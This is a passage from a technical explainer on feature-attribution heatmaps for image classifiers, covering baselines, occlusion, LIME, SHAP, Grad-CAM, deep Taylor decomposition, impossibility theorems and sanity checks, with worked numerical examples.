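According to Sarpong and Commey, a black baseline is almost always wrong for images, and a blurred copy of the image or the average training image is more suitable. They cite experiments in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could change the sign of most attributions. But blurring hardly changes a uniform area such as a clear sky, so with a blurred baseline that area gets little attribution even if the network relies on it. Another option is to use many training images as baselines and average the results. No single colour is then ignored, but the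 heatmap describes how the image differs from the training set as a whole.

### Taking parts away

Occlusion covers a patch of the image, for example with a grey square, and records the drop in the score:

attribution of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior, but it can miss pixels that are redundant with each other. For example, if the function is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both pixels are white, the output is 1. Covering either pixel leaves the output at 1, so both pixels get zero, although covering both would reduce the output to 0. This is the reverse of what happened with the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each pixel seemed to account for the full output.

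Image classifiers show this redundancy too, not just toy functions. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, for a significant number of images, a classifier could reach a confident prediction from several combinations of regions. The paper therefore replaces the single heatmap with a graph that shows how the confidence changes depending on which regions are present.

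A covered image may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Filling the covered area with realistic content from a generative model avoids the grey square, but the heatmap then depends on that model too.

LIME covers many parts at once. It divides the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), switches random combinations of them off, and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear model to these scores, with one on-off variable zᵢ per superpixel:

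g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

The fit gives more weight to combinations that resemble the original image, and usually includes a penalty that keeps the model simple. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions. They depend on the segmentation, fill colour, weighting and random sample, so heatmaps of the same image can differ between runs. The linear model may also fit badly. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both pixels white, an equally weighted fit over all four on-off combinations gives each pixel 0.5 and a constant of −0.25. It predicts 0.75 for the original image, but the true output is 1.

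Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the pixels or superpixels are the members. Start from a baseline, switch the features on one by one in some order, and record how much each changes the score when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

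The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. Occlusion uses only the term in which all the other features are present. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the Shapley values are 0.5 each, so the formula gives the even split that seemed fair earlier.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features takes 2^d scores, too many even for the pixels of a tiny image. SHAP, the family of methods that brought Shapley values into common use, therefore approximates them. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if all combinations of features are included. Like LIME, it usually works on superpixels. Users still have to decide how to represent an absent feature, and many of the combinations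 produce half-empty images that no camera would take.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Take min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients assign all of it to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

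### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains regions of the image. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each feature map Aᵏ by the average slope of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

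heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM in effect compares the active feature maps with inactive ones. Its heatmap starts as a grid that may have as few as 7 × 7 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the image. This enlargement produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM, so their edges carry no information about individual pixels.

Averaging the slopes can also highlight the wrong place. Suppose the only feature map has two cells, both with activation 1, and the score is 2A₁ − A₂ = 1. The average slope is 0.5, so the heatmap shows 0.5 in both cells, although the second cell lowers the score. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope and gets 2 and −1. The two methods agree, apart from a constant factor, if the network averages each feature map and passes the averages to a linear layer, because all cells of a map then have the same slope.

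### One small network, many heatmaps

The three-pixel network from the derivation of deep Taylor decomposition shows how these choices affect the heatmap. Its image was (1, 2, 1) on a scale from 0 to 2, its neurons were h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and its output was h₁ + h₂ = 3 + 2 = 5. Grad-CAM is missing from the table because the network has no feature maps.

| Method | Comparison | Heatmap | Sum |
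|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny change in one pixel | (1, 2, 0) | 3 |
| Gradient × input | black, by extending the slope | (1, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | black image | (1, 4, 0) | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | mid-grey image | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | white image | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Occlusion | one pixel black | (1, 4, 0) | 5 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | random pixels black | (1, 3.5, 0) | 4.5 |
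| Shapley values | black, over all orders | (1.17, 3.67, 0.17) | 5 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, z⁺ rule | a separate root point for each neuron | (1.50, 2.83, 0.67) | 5 |

Most of the values in the table are computed from the same function with different references. With the white baseline, the second pixel gets no attribution because it is already white, even though it is the brightest pixel and the most important by most other measures.

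The third pixel gets 0.67 under the z⁺ rule for a different reason. Its opposite effects on the two neurons cancel in the output, but the rule doesn't capture this because it treats each neuron separately and counts only positive contributions. The number is defensible as a record of what contributed to an active neuron, but a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the score depends on this pixel.

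The Shapley value of 0.17 is small for a different reason. Among the six possible orders, the third pixel comes first in two and raises the output by 1, since h₁ is still off and cannot decrease. In one order it follows only the first pixel and lowers the output by 1. In the other three it makes no difference, so the average is 1/6.

Layer-by-layer rules also depend on how the network is built. Consider two ways to compute the brighter of two pixels:

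max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, x₁)

The two networks give the same output for all non-negative pixel values, and both meet the conditions for the z⁺ rule. For the image (2, 1), both output 2, but the rule gives (1, 1) for the first network and (2, 0) for the second. Someone comparing the z⁺ heatmaps of two separately trained networks may therefore see differences that come from the networks' wiring, even if the networks behave identically. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a similar counterexample for LRP and for DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad and SHAP depend only on the function the network computes.

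### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. Most of them checked whether the top features, their order and their signs matched. The researchers turned these criteria into measures and applied them to six methods: plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP.

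The image experiment compared explanations of predictions by ResNet-18, a classifier with 1,000 classes, on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions outlined by the dataset's annotators, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, and their top regions overlapped by 95%. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

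This does not show that LIME and KernelSHAP are reliable and gradients are not. LIME and KernelSHAP are two versions of one regression, and a typical PASCAL VOC photograph has only a handful of annotated regions to rank. A pixel ranking orders tens of thousands of pixels, and tiny differences decide many of their positions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the amount of disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided.

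Their results on tabular data point to another cause. On records of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The formulas predict this split, because the first two methods compute slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by feature values to compute contributions.

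Users still face this problem because software tends to present all these numbers as "importance". Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant data. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation chosen for its plausibility is unlikely to reveal that a model works in an unexpected way. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve them.

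*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. But agreement is weak evidence that heatmaps are right, because methods that use the same reference image can miss the same relevant pixels. For the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the image (1, 0), occlusion with black and integrated gradients from black produce the same heatmap. Both give the dark pixel x₂ zero relevance, even though brightening it would lower the output.

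*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses data in which logic gates determine the class and some inputs are irrelevant by design, so the right answer is known. Scores for irrelevant inputs often correlated with those for the gates' inputs, most strongly for backpropagation methods and least for methods that only alter the input. However, the study calls this correlation hard to interpret, and few of the individual cases were statistically significant.

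### What a reader needs to know about a heatmap

In a taxonomy posted as a preprint in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey trace most such differences to five choices: what a feature's absence means, which reference the method uses, which path it takes from that reference to the image, how it alters the input, and what quantity it conserves when it works backward through a network. They turn these choices into a ten-item checklist and illustrate it with integrated gradients for an image classifier.

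| What to state | Sarpong and Commey's image example |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
| Features and display | single pixels |
| Baseline | the image after a strong blur |
| Meaning of "absent" | the pixel takes its value from the baseline |
| Path or sampling | straight line, 200 steps |
| Mathematical guarantees | attributions add up to the difference in score, among others |
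| Approximation error | below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| Sanity check | the heatmap changes when the weights are random |
| Faithfulness or stability | one measured value for each |
| Known failure modes | saturation, unnatural images along the path |

The second row should also state whether the heatmap shows signed or absolute values, because absolute values can make evidence against the class look like evidence for it. It should also state whether the values were smoothed, clipped or rescaled. Sarpong and Commey require this information, but their example omits it.

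They also argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Before calling two heatmaps contradictory, one should check that both explain the same score at the same level of detail, then compare their references and notions of absence, and then measure each method's approximation error. The 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad fails the second check, so it is weak evidence about ResNet-18. The checklist doesn't settle which reference to choose, though, because that depends on what the user wants to know. In the example with the bright and dark pixels, both baselines would pass if fully documented.

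### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. For each token, an attention layer then outputs a weighted sum over all the tokens, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the content of token j and aⱼ is the attention it receives. The attention weights are positive, add up to one, and depend on how well the tokens match.

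Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP also work on vision transformers, because they need only gradients or scores, and the image patches are convenient units to remove. The rules of deep Taylor decomposition don't carry over directly, because they assume a neuron with fixed weights whose output is zero at some root point. Attention weights are computed from the image and never reach zero.

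The simplest case of the problem is a product, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). Gradient × input gives each factor 1, for a total of twice the output. Sarpong and Commey use the same function to illustrate baselines. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each factor 0.5, but with (1, 0) they give x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. In an attention layer, an attribution method must similarly divide credit between a patch's content and the matching that directed attention to it. Treating the attention weights as constants makes the layer linear, so LRP rules apply again, but the heatmap then doesn't show why those patches received attention.

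Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of LRP that passes the class score back through the attention layers and the layers between them, conserving the score at each step. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), adds propagation rules designed for attention.

Many users display the raw attention weights. Attention rollout refines this by combining the weights across layers. It multiplies the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the direct connection that carries each token past the layer. The class score doesn't appear in this formula, so the heatmap is the same for every class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) measured this effect in transformers that classify text. For raw attention, rollout and a partial form of LRP, the token rankings for two different classes had a correlation near 1. The correlation was below 0.05 for several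 methods that combine attention or activations with the gradient of the class score.

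## Does the mathematics guarantee that a heatmap is correct?

Several attribution methods have mathematical arguments in their favour. Deep Taylor decomposition derives its rules from Taylor's theorem, and integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy lists of axioms. Some researchers treat such arguments as grounds for trust. In a 2022 overview, for example, Holzinger and colleagues praise LRP for its "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) quote that sentence and then examine the theory. They had a particular reason to do so because in 2020, in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf had reported that heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods do not depend on the weights of a network's later layers, which the theory had not predicted.

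### How far a Taylor expansion reaches

A network of rectifiers is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region every rectifier either stays on or stays off, so the gradient is constant. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the image. If the root point lies in another region, the gradient there may be largely unrelated to the gradient at the image, and nothing limits the error.

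These regions can be tiny, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Sixt and Landgraf prove that deep Taylor decomposition has the same problem, even though it expands one neuron at a time. A neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, so the function that the method expands has at least the kinks of those layers. The region of permitted root points is therefore never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer to the output.

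With a single layer of rectifiers, this causes no trouble, because a neuron's only kink is where its sum reaches zero, and the rules place the root point exactly there. Problems can arise with a second layer. Suppose two hidden neurons each copy one pixel, and the output is max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1.5), where a₁ and a₂ are their activations. If both pixels are white (value 1), the output is 0.5, and the z⁺ rule gives each hidden neuron a relevance of 0.25. To pass the first neuron's relevance on to its pixel, the rule uses a root point where that pixel is black and the neuron is off. But the output neuron already switches off when the pixel dims to 0.5. The output's gradient is therefore zero at the root point, although it is 1 for each pixel at the original image.

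The training-free relevance model hides the problem. It treats the first neuron's relevance as 0.25 times its activation, so it predicts a relevance of 0.125 when the pixel is at half brightness. The actual relevance there is zero, because the output is zero. Sixt and Landgraf point out that such a factor could at best be constant within one linear region, and that the training-free method does nothing to keep the root point inside that region.

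Still, the resulting heatmap gives each pixel 0.25, which is sensible for two pixels that play the same role. A faulty derivation removes one reason to believe that a heatmap is right, but the heatmap may still be right.

Requiring biases to be zero or negative doesn't repair the derivation either. Montavon and colleagues introduced this requirement so that the black image would always be a root point. In the example, the sum inside the output neuron is −1.5 for a black image, so the output is zero as required, but the gradient is zero too. The black image therefore lies in a different linear region from any image with a positive output. An image can always fade to black without leaving its linear region if the biases are exactly zero, but negative biases remove that guarantee.

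### One random network, 1,000 inputs

Sixt and Landgraf also checked how often the root points fall in the right region. They built a network of three layers, each with ten inputs and ten rectifier neurons, with random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1, computed the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input.

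If the root points met the theory's condition, the two gradients would always agree. For the γ rule with γ = 1, they agreed in 38.70% of cases. They also disagreed in some cases for the basic LRP rule, the w² rule and the z⁺ rule. Because two separate regions can have the same gradient, the root points may meet the condition less often than the gradients agree.

The network's output was exactly the same for 13.85% of the γ rule's root points as for the original input. Such a point can hardly explain the output. However, the pseudocode uses the input itself as the root point of any neuron with zero relevance, so some of the matches in both figures may come from such neurons.

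The network was small and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf consider this enough because a single counterexample disproves a general claim, and because deeper networks have more regions and should do worse. The first point is sound if the claim is that the derivation holds for every rectifier network, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained image classifier. The test counts any difference in gradient as a failure, although a root point just across a border between regions, where the gradient is almost the same, may do little harm.

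### Root points that stay and root points that move

A second result concerns what happens when every root point does lie in the right region. Suppose that each layer's root points are locally constant, meaning that they don't move when the image changes slightly. It would be natural to work this way, for instance by finding one good root point per linear region and reusing it. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the relevance of pixel i is then

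Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + (∂f/∂xᵢ at x) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If the root point is black and has no relevance of its own, the result is gradient × input. Each layer's relevance is a slope times a distance from a fixed point, so when the method differentiates it for the next layer down, only the slope remains. By the chain rule, multiplying these slopes through all the layers gives the network's ordinary gradient. The layered procedure therefore produces the kind of heatmap that Montavon and colleagues had hoped to improve on.

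If the root points move with the image, the calculation has an extra term for the rate at which they move, and the theory hardly restricts that rate. A small example shows how much the heatmap depends on it. Two hidden neurons copy two white pixels, and the output is their sum, 2. All reference points are mid-grey (0.5 for each pixel), where the output is 1, so the heatmap has to divide a difference of 1 between the two pixels.

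With fixed reference points, the first neuron's relevance is a₁ − 0.5, which goes to the first pixel, and the heatmap is (0.5, 0.5). If we replace the first neuron's reference value with 0.5 + a₁ − a₂, it is still 0.5 for this image, because both activations are 1. But the neuron's relevance becomes a₁ − (0.5 + a₁ − a₂) = a₂ − 0.5, which depends only on the second pixel, so the heatmap becomes (0, 1). Other choices give (1, 0) or any other division, although every reference point for this image remains mid-grey. This is what Sixt and Landgraf mean when they write that the theory can justify any explanation.

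Replacing the rectifier with a smooth function such as softplus might avoid the regions, but it would make first-order expansions inexact. Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer adds another order of derivatives, so a network with n layers would involve derivatives of order n. They consider the behaviour of these chains of derivatives unclear.

In practice, nobody exploits the moving root points to obtain an arbitrary heatmap. The published rules treat the relevance factors as constants, so the rate at which a root point moves is not part of the computation, and a given network and rule always produce the same heatmap for an image. However, the theory does not determine which rule to use. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy their four axioms, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

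The method's inventors claimed less for it than some of its later supporters did. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues write that LRP corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition "in some cases". In a 2019 overview that Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues advise users to inspect the layers of their network and to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This can be defended as engineering, in which people take candidate rules from the expansion and choose among them by experience, but then the derivation is no evidence that a particular heatmap is right. Asking people which explanations they understand best also favours heatmaps that look plausible.

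*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the z⁺ rule without root points, as gradient × input on a modified network. The gradient passes only through each neuron's positive contributions, and a fixed factor scales it so that the neuron's value stays the same. In the three-pixel network, h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) has positive contributions of 4 and a value of 3 for the image (1, 2, 1). The slopes 2 and 1 therefore shrink by a factor of ¾ to 1.5 and 0.75. Multiplied by the pixel values 1 and 2, they give 1.5 for each of the first two pixels, the same result as the z⁺ rule. A z⁺ heatmap therefore describes the modified network accurately, but how well it describes the original network depends on how much the omitted negative contributions matter.

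### Why adding up to the score is not enough

Integrated gradients and SHAP have firmer foundations, since their axioms hold as theorems. The difficulty lies in what users infer from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper published in PNAS in 2024, study a user who sees the attribution of one feature and wants to know how the output would respond if that feature changed. They consider methods with two properties:

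- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, which may be one image or many.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

For a model with one input pixel, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the output at the pixel's actual value minus the output at the baseline. Here are four such models, with the pixel at 0.5 and a black baseline.

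| Output as a function of the pixel x | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of brightening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| min(4x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| min(8x, 3 − 4x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| min(4x, 2 − 4x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | falls |

The attribution depends on the model's output at two points, but the user is asking about the slope near one of them. The output there could rise, stay the same or fall when the attribution is 1, and it could fall steeply even when the attribution is 0.

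Linearity extends the argument to whole images, because one can build a model that depends only on the chosen pixel, and the other pixels then don't affect that pixel's attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, some model has both. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the image with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Rectifier networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

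The main theorem puts this in terms of a test. The user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that brightening the pixel raises the output or that it lowers it. Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct decisions when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed rate when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. For any complete and linear method,

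specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the heatmap and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The impossibility theorem concerns what a user can learn from the numbers, and integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of its axioms. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate it when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They also note a separate weakness, that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any heatmap while hardly changing the model's prediction.

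The plain gradient does better on one narrow question, whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects this sensitivity. In the table, the slopes at 0.5 are 2, 0, −4 and −4, which match the last column. The gradient can also fail for larger changes, as in the second model, where the output has saturated.

### From the worst case to trained networks

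A worst-case theorem covers models that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that real data and training might supply the missing structure, and they respond in two ways. They first consider an average over very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and half of these models.

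They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 examples per network. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. One task was to tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other was to tell whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

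SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but all five methods performed close to guessing on the image tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular models were simpler, which makes slopes more informative about larger changes.

The image results are less relevant to how people use heatmaps. The features were single pixels, and each test used a sample of ten of them. Changing one pixel by 10% hardly affects most image classifiers, and smaller changes sometimes didn't alter the computed output at all. People who look at a heatmap usually care about a patch, such as a face or a watermark. The experiment does show that the theorem's negative conclusion about single pixels also applies to ordinary trained networks, which the proof alone could not establish.

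### Whether deep Taylor decomposition is covered

Deep Taylor decomposition only partly fits the theorem's definitions. If the method's conditions hold, the relevances add up to the output, and the output is zero for a black image, so the method is complete with respect to a black baseline. But the definition requires completeness for every baseline, and the method has no baseline that a user could change.

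It is not linear in the required sense. Consider this network of two pixels:

max(0, max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂))

For pixel values of zero or more, the output is x₁. A linear method must give the second pixel zero. With two white pixels, the z⁺ rule sends the whole relevance of 1 to the first hidden neuron, because the second hidden neuron has a negative weight. The rule then divides this relevance equally between the pixels. The heatmap is therefore (0.5, 0.5), even though the second pixel cannot affect the output for any image.

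So the theorem as stated doesn't apply to deep Taylor decomposition, at least with the z⁺ rule, but the underlying problem remains because it requires only conservation. Networks without positive biases can compute the first three functions in the table near x = 0.5. For example, the third is 8x − max(0, 12x − 3). If such a network connects to a single pixel, the z⁺ rule must assign the whole score to that pixel, so the relevance is 1 in all three cases. From this relevance, a user can do no better than random guessing at whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output.

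### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what one wants to know and then evaluating the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the question is whether any value of a pixel within a distance δ of its current value changes the output by at least ε. One tries n random values in that range and answers yes if any of them has such an effect. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, a strong effect cannot hide in an arbitrarily narrow range of values, and random trials eventually find it. The test never raises a false alarm, and its probability of detecting a real effect is at least

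1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a watermark of ten pixels, under the same limits, requires about 20,000 evaluations for a probability above 90%.

A watermark may cover several thousand pixels rather than ten, and no one could search all combinations of their values. In practice, one would have to try a limited number of realistic alterations, such as removing or moving the watermark, and give up the guarantee. The rate L is also hard to know for a large network. Even so, altering the image measures what the user asked about, whereas an integrated-gradients heatmap describes the difference from a baseline.

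### A pixel that cancels noise

The impossibility theorem takes for granted that a correct explanation reports how the model responds to its inputs. The work on suppressor variables questions that assumption. A suppressor, like the wall pixel that cancelled the daylight on an object, carries no information about the class on its own. Written with signal and noise, that example becomes:

x₁ = signal + noise

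x₂ = noise

f = x₁ − x₂ = signal

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Multiplying each weight by its input value gives attributions of (4, −3).

The attributions also vary with the noise when the signal stays the same. They are (1, 0) with no noise and (11, −10) with noise of 10. The classifier recovers the same signal each time, with an output of 1, but someone who compared the three heatmaps might conclude that it had used different evidence.

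Using the average input as the baseline reduces these numbers but doesn't solve the problem. If the average signal is 0 and the average noise is 2, the attributions for the input (4, 3) become (2, −1). The second feature gets an attribution of zero only when the noise equals its average.

For deep Taylor decomposition, the answer depends on the rule. Take f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, where x₂ is only noise. The z⁺ rule gives (1, 0) because it ignores negative contributions, while the w² rule gives (0.5, 0.5). The z⁺ rule's clean result depends partly on how the noise is encoded. If the second feature instead records darkness, 5 − noise, its value is 2, and the equivalent classifier is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 5), which still outputs 1. The z⁺ rule then gives (0.67, 0.33), assigning a third of the relevance to a feature that still contains only noise.

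### Error or true report

Haufe and colleagues regard such attributions as a failure because they do not serve the purposes people want explanations for. The attributions mislead experts such as the radiologist, and they cannot show whether a model relies on a confounder, which is something that is not part of the question but happens to correlate with the class. A high score for a feature that identifies the hospital could mean that the classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut, or equally that it is removing the hospital's influence from the rest of the image.

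*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* supports this position with a benchmark. It generates linear data in which only features statistically related to the target count as important, and finds that many popular methods perform poorly when suppressors are present. This result follows partly from that definition of importance, since a method that faithfully reports the weights of f = x₁ − x₂ must fail. The benchmark shows that these methods cannot be used to find where the class is visible in the data, but not that they misdescribe the model.

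The opposite standard is that the heatmap should describe the model. Bilodeau and colleagues use this standard to define their test for spurious features, in which a model depends on a feature if changing that feature changes the output. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers f by 1, so a heatmap that assigns zero to x₂ would mislead an auditor checking whether the output is sensitive to this pixel.

The two theoretical criticisms therefore conflict over x₂. The statistical standard requires a score of zero and the standard of altered inputs requires a nonzero score, so no heatmap with one number per pixel can meet both. Weight times value gives (4, −3), which is accurate as a report on the model but not as a map of the evidence. The z⁺ rule gives (1, 0), which is accurate only as a map of the evidence.

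It seems reasonable to call (4, −3) a true report if the reader knows what kind of report it is. The criticism by Haufe and colleagues matters in practice because many users don't know this.

### Correlated pixels and retrained networks

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry almost the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is not what the word means in the work of Bilodeau and colleagues.

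Two pixels whose brightness values, x₁ and x₂, are always equal are enough to illustrate the proof. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ then give identical outputs for every image in the data, and training could produce either. A faithful ranking puts the first pixel on top for one model and the second pixel on top for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two pixels unranked, which makes it incomplete. The theorem assumes little beyond the existence of equally good models that rely on different features (the Rashomon property), so it applies whichever attribution method produced the ranking.

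The paper also shows that the remaining possible compromises form exactly two families, one of which uses an ensemble of models instead of a single one. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified 305 theorems from the paper, starting from 16 axioms. The core impossibility result doesn't depend on any of them. Verification rules out errors in the checked steps, but it cannot show that the definitions match what a reader of heatmaps wants.

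How much the result matters depends on the task. Someone auditing one deployed classifier can give up stability, because the audit concerns only that network, not others that training might have produced. Stability is harder to give up for a researcher who hopes to learn from heatmaps which tissue indicates a disease, because if two neighbouring areas of a scan are almost interchangeable, retraining the classifier on the same scans may shift the heatmap from one area to the other.

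## Does the heatmap change when the class or the trained weights change?

If a heatmap reflects what a classifier computed, it should change when someone replaces the weights in the classifier's upper layers with random numbers, because this makes the class scores worthless. It should also change when a user asks about "cat" instead of "dog" in a photograph of both animals, because different weights produce the two scores. These requirements are easier to meet than the test in the impossibility theorem, since the heatmap only has to depend on the weights behind the decision and need not predict the effect of any change to the image. Several popular methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, still don't meet them.

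### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the first demand on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output down towards the pixels, and compared the heatmaps after each stage with the originals. They did the same with small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

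One similarity measure was the rank correlation between two heatmaps, computed with or without the signs of the attributions. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding patches and equals 1 for identical images.

The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed with the weights, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. By SSIM alone, though, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every rectifier on the way back, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these heatmaps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept both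 methods' heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own run, they confirmed that guided backpropagation doesn't respond to the later layers.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the attributions. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, because both methods multiply by pixel values and so reproduce some of the image whatever the weights are. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

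In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps differed clearly from those for a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, many signs in the heatmap changed but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake these heatmaps for legitimate ones.

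They also show that an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no classifier, produces pictures much like some heatmaps. A network with one convolutional layer and a single 3 × 3 filter helps explain the resemblance. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding neurons are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. The outline of a bird in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

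### Why the z⁺ rule loses the class

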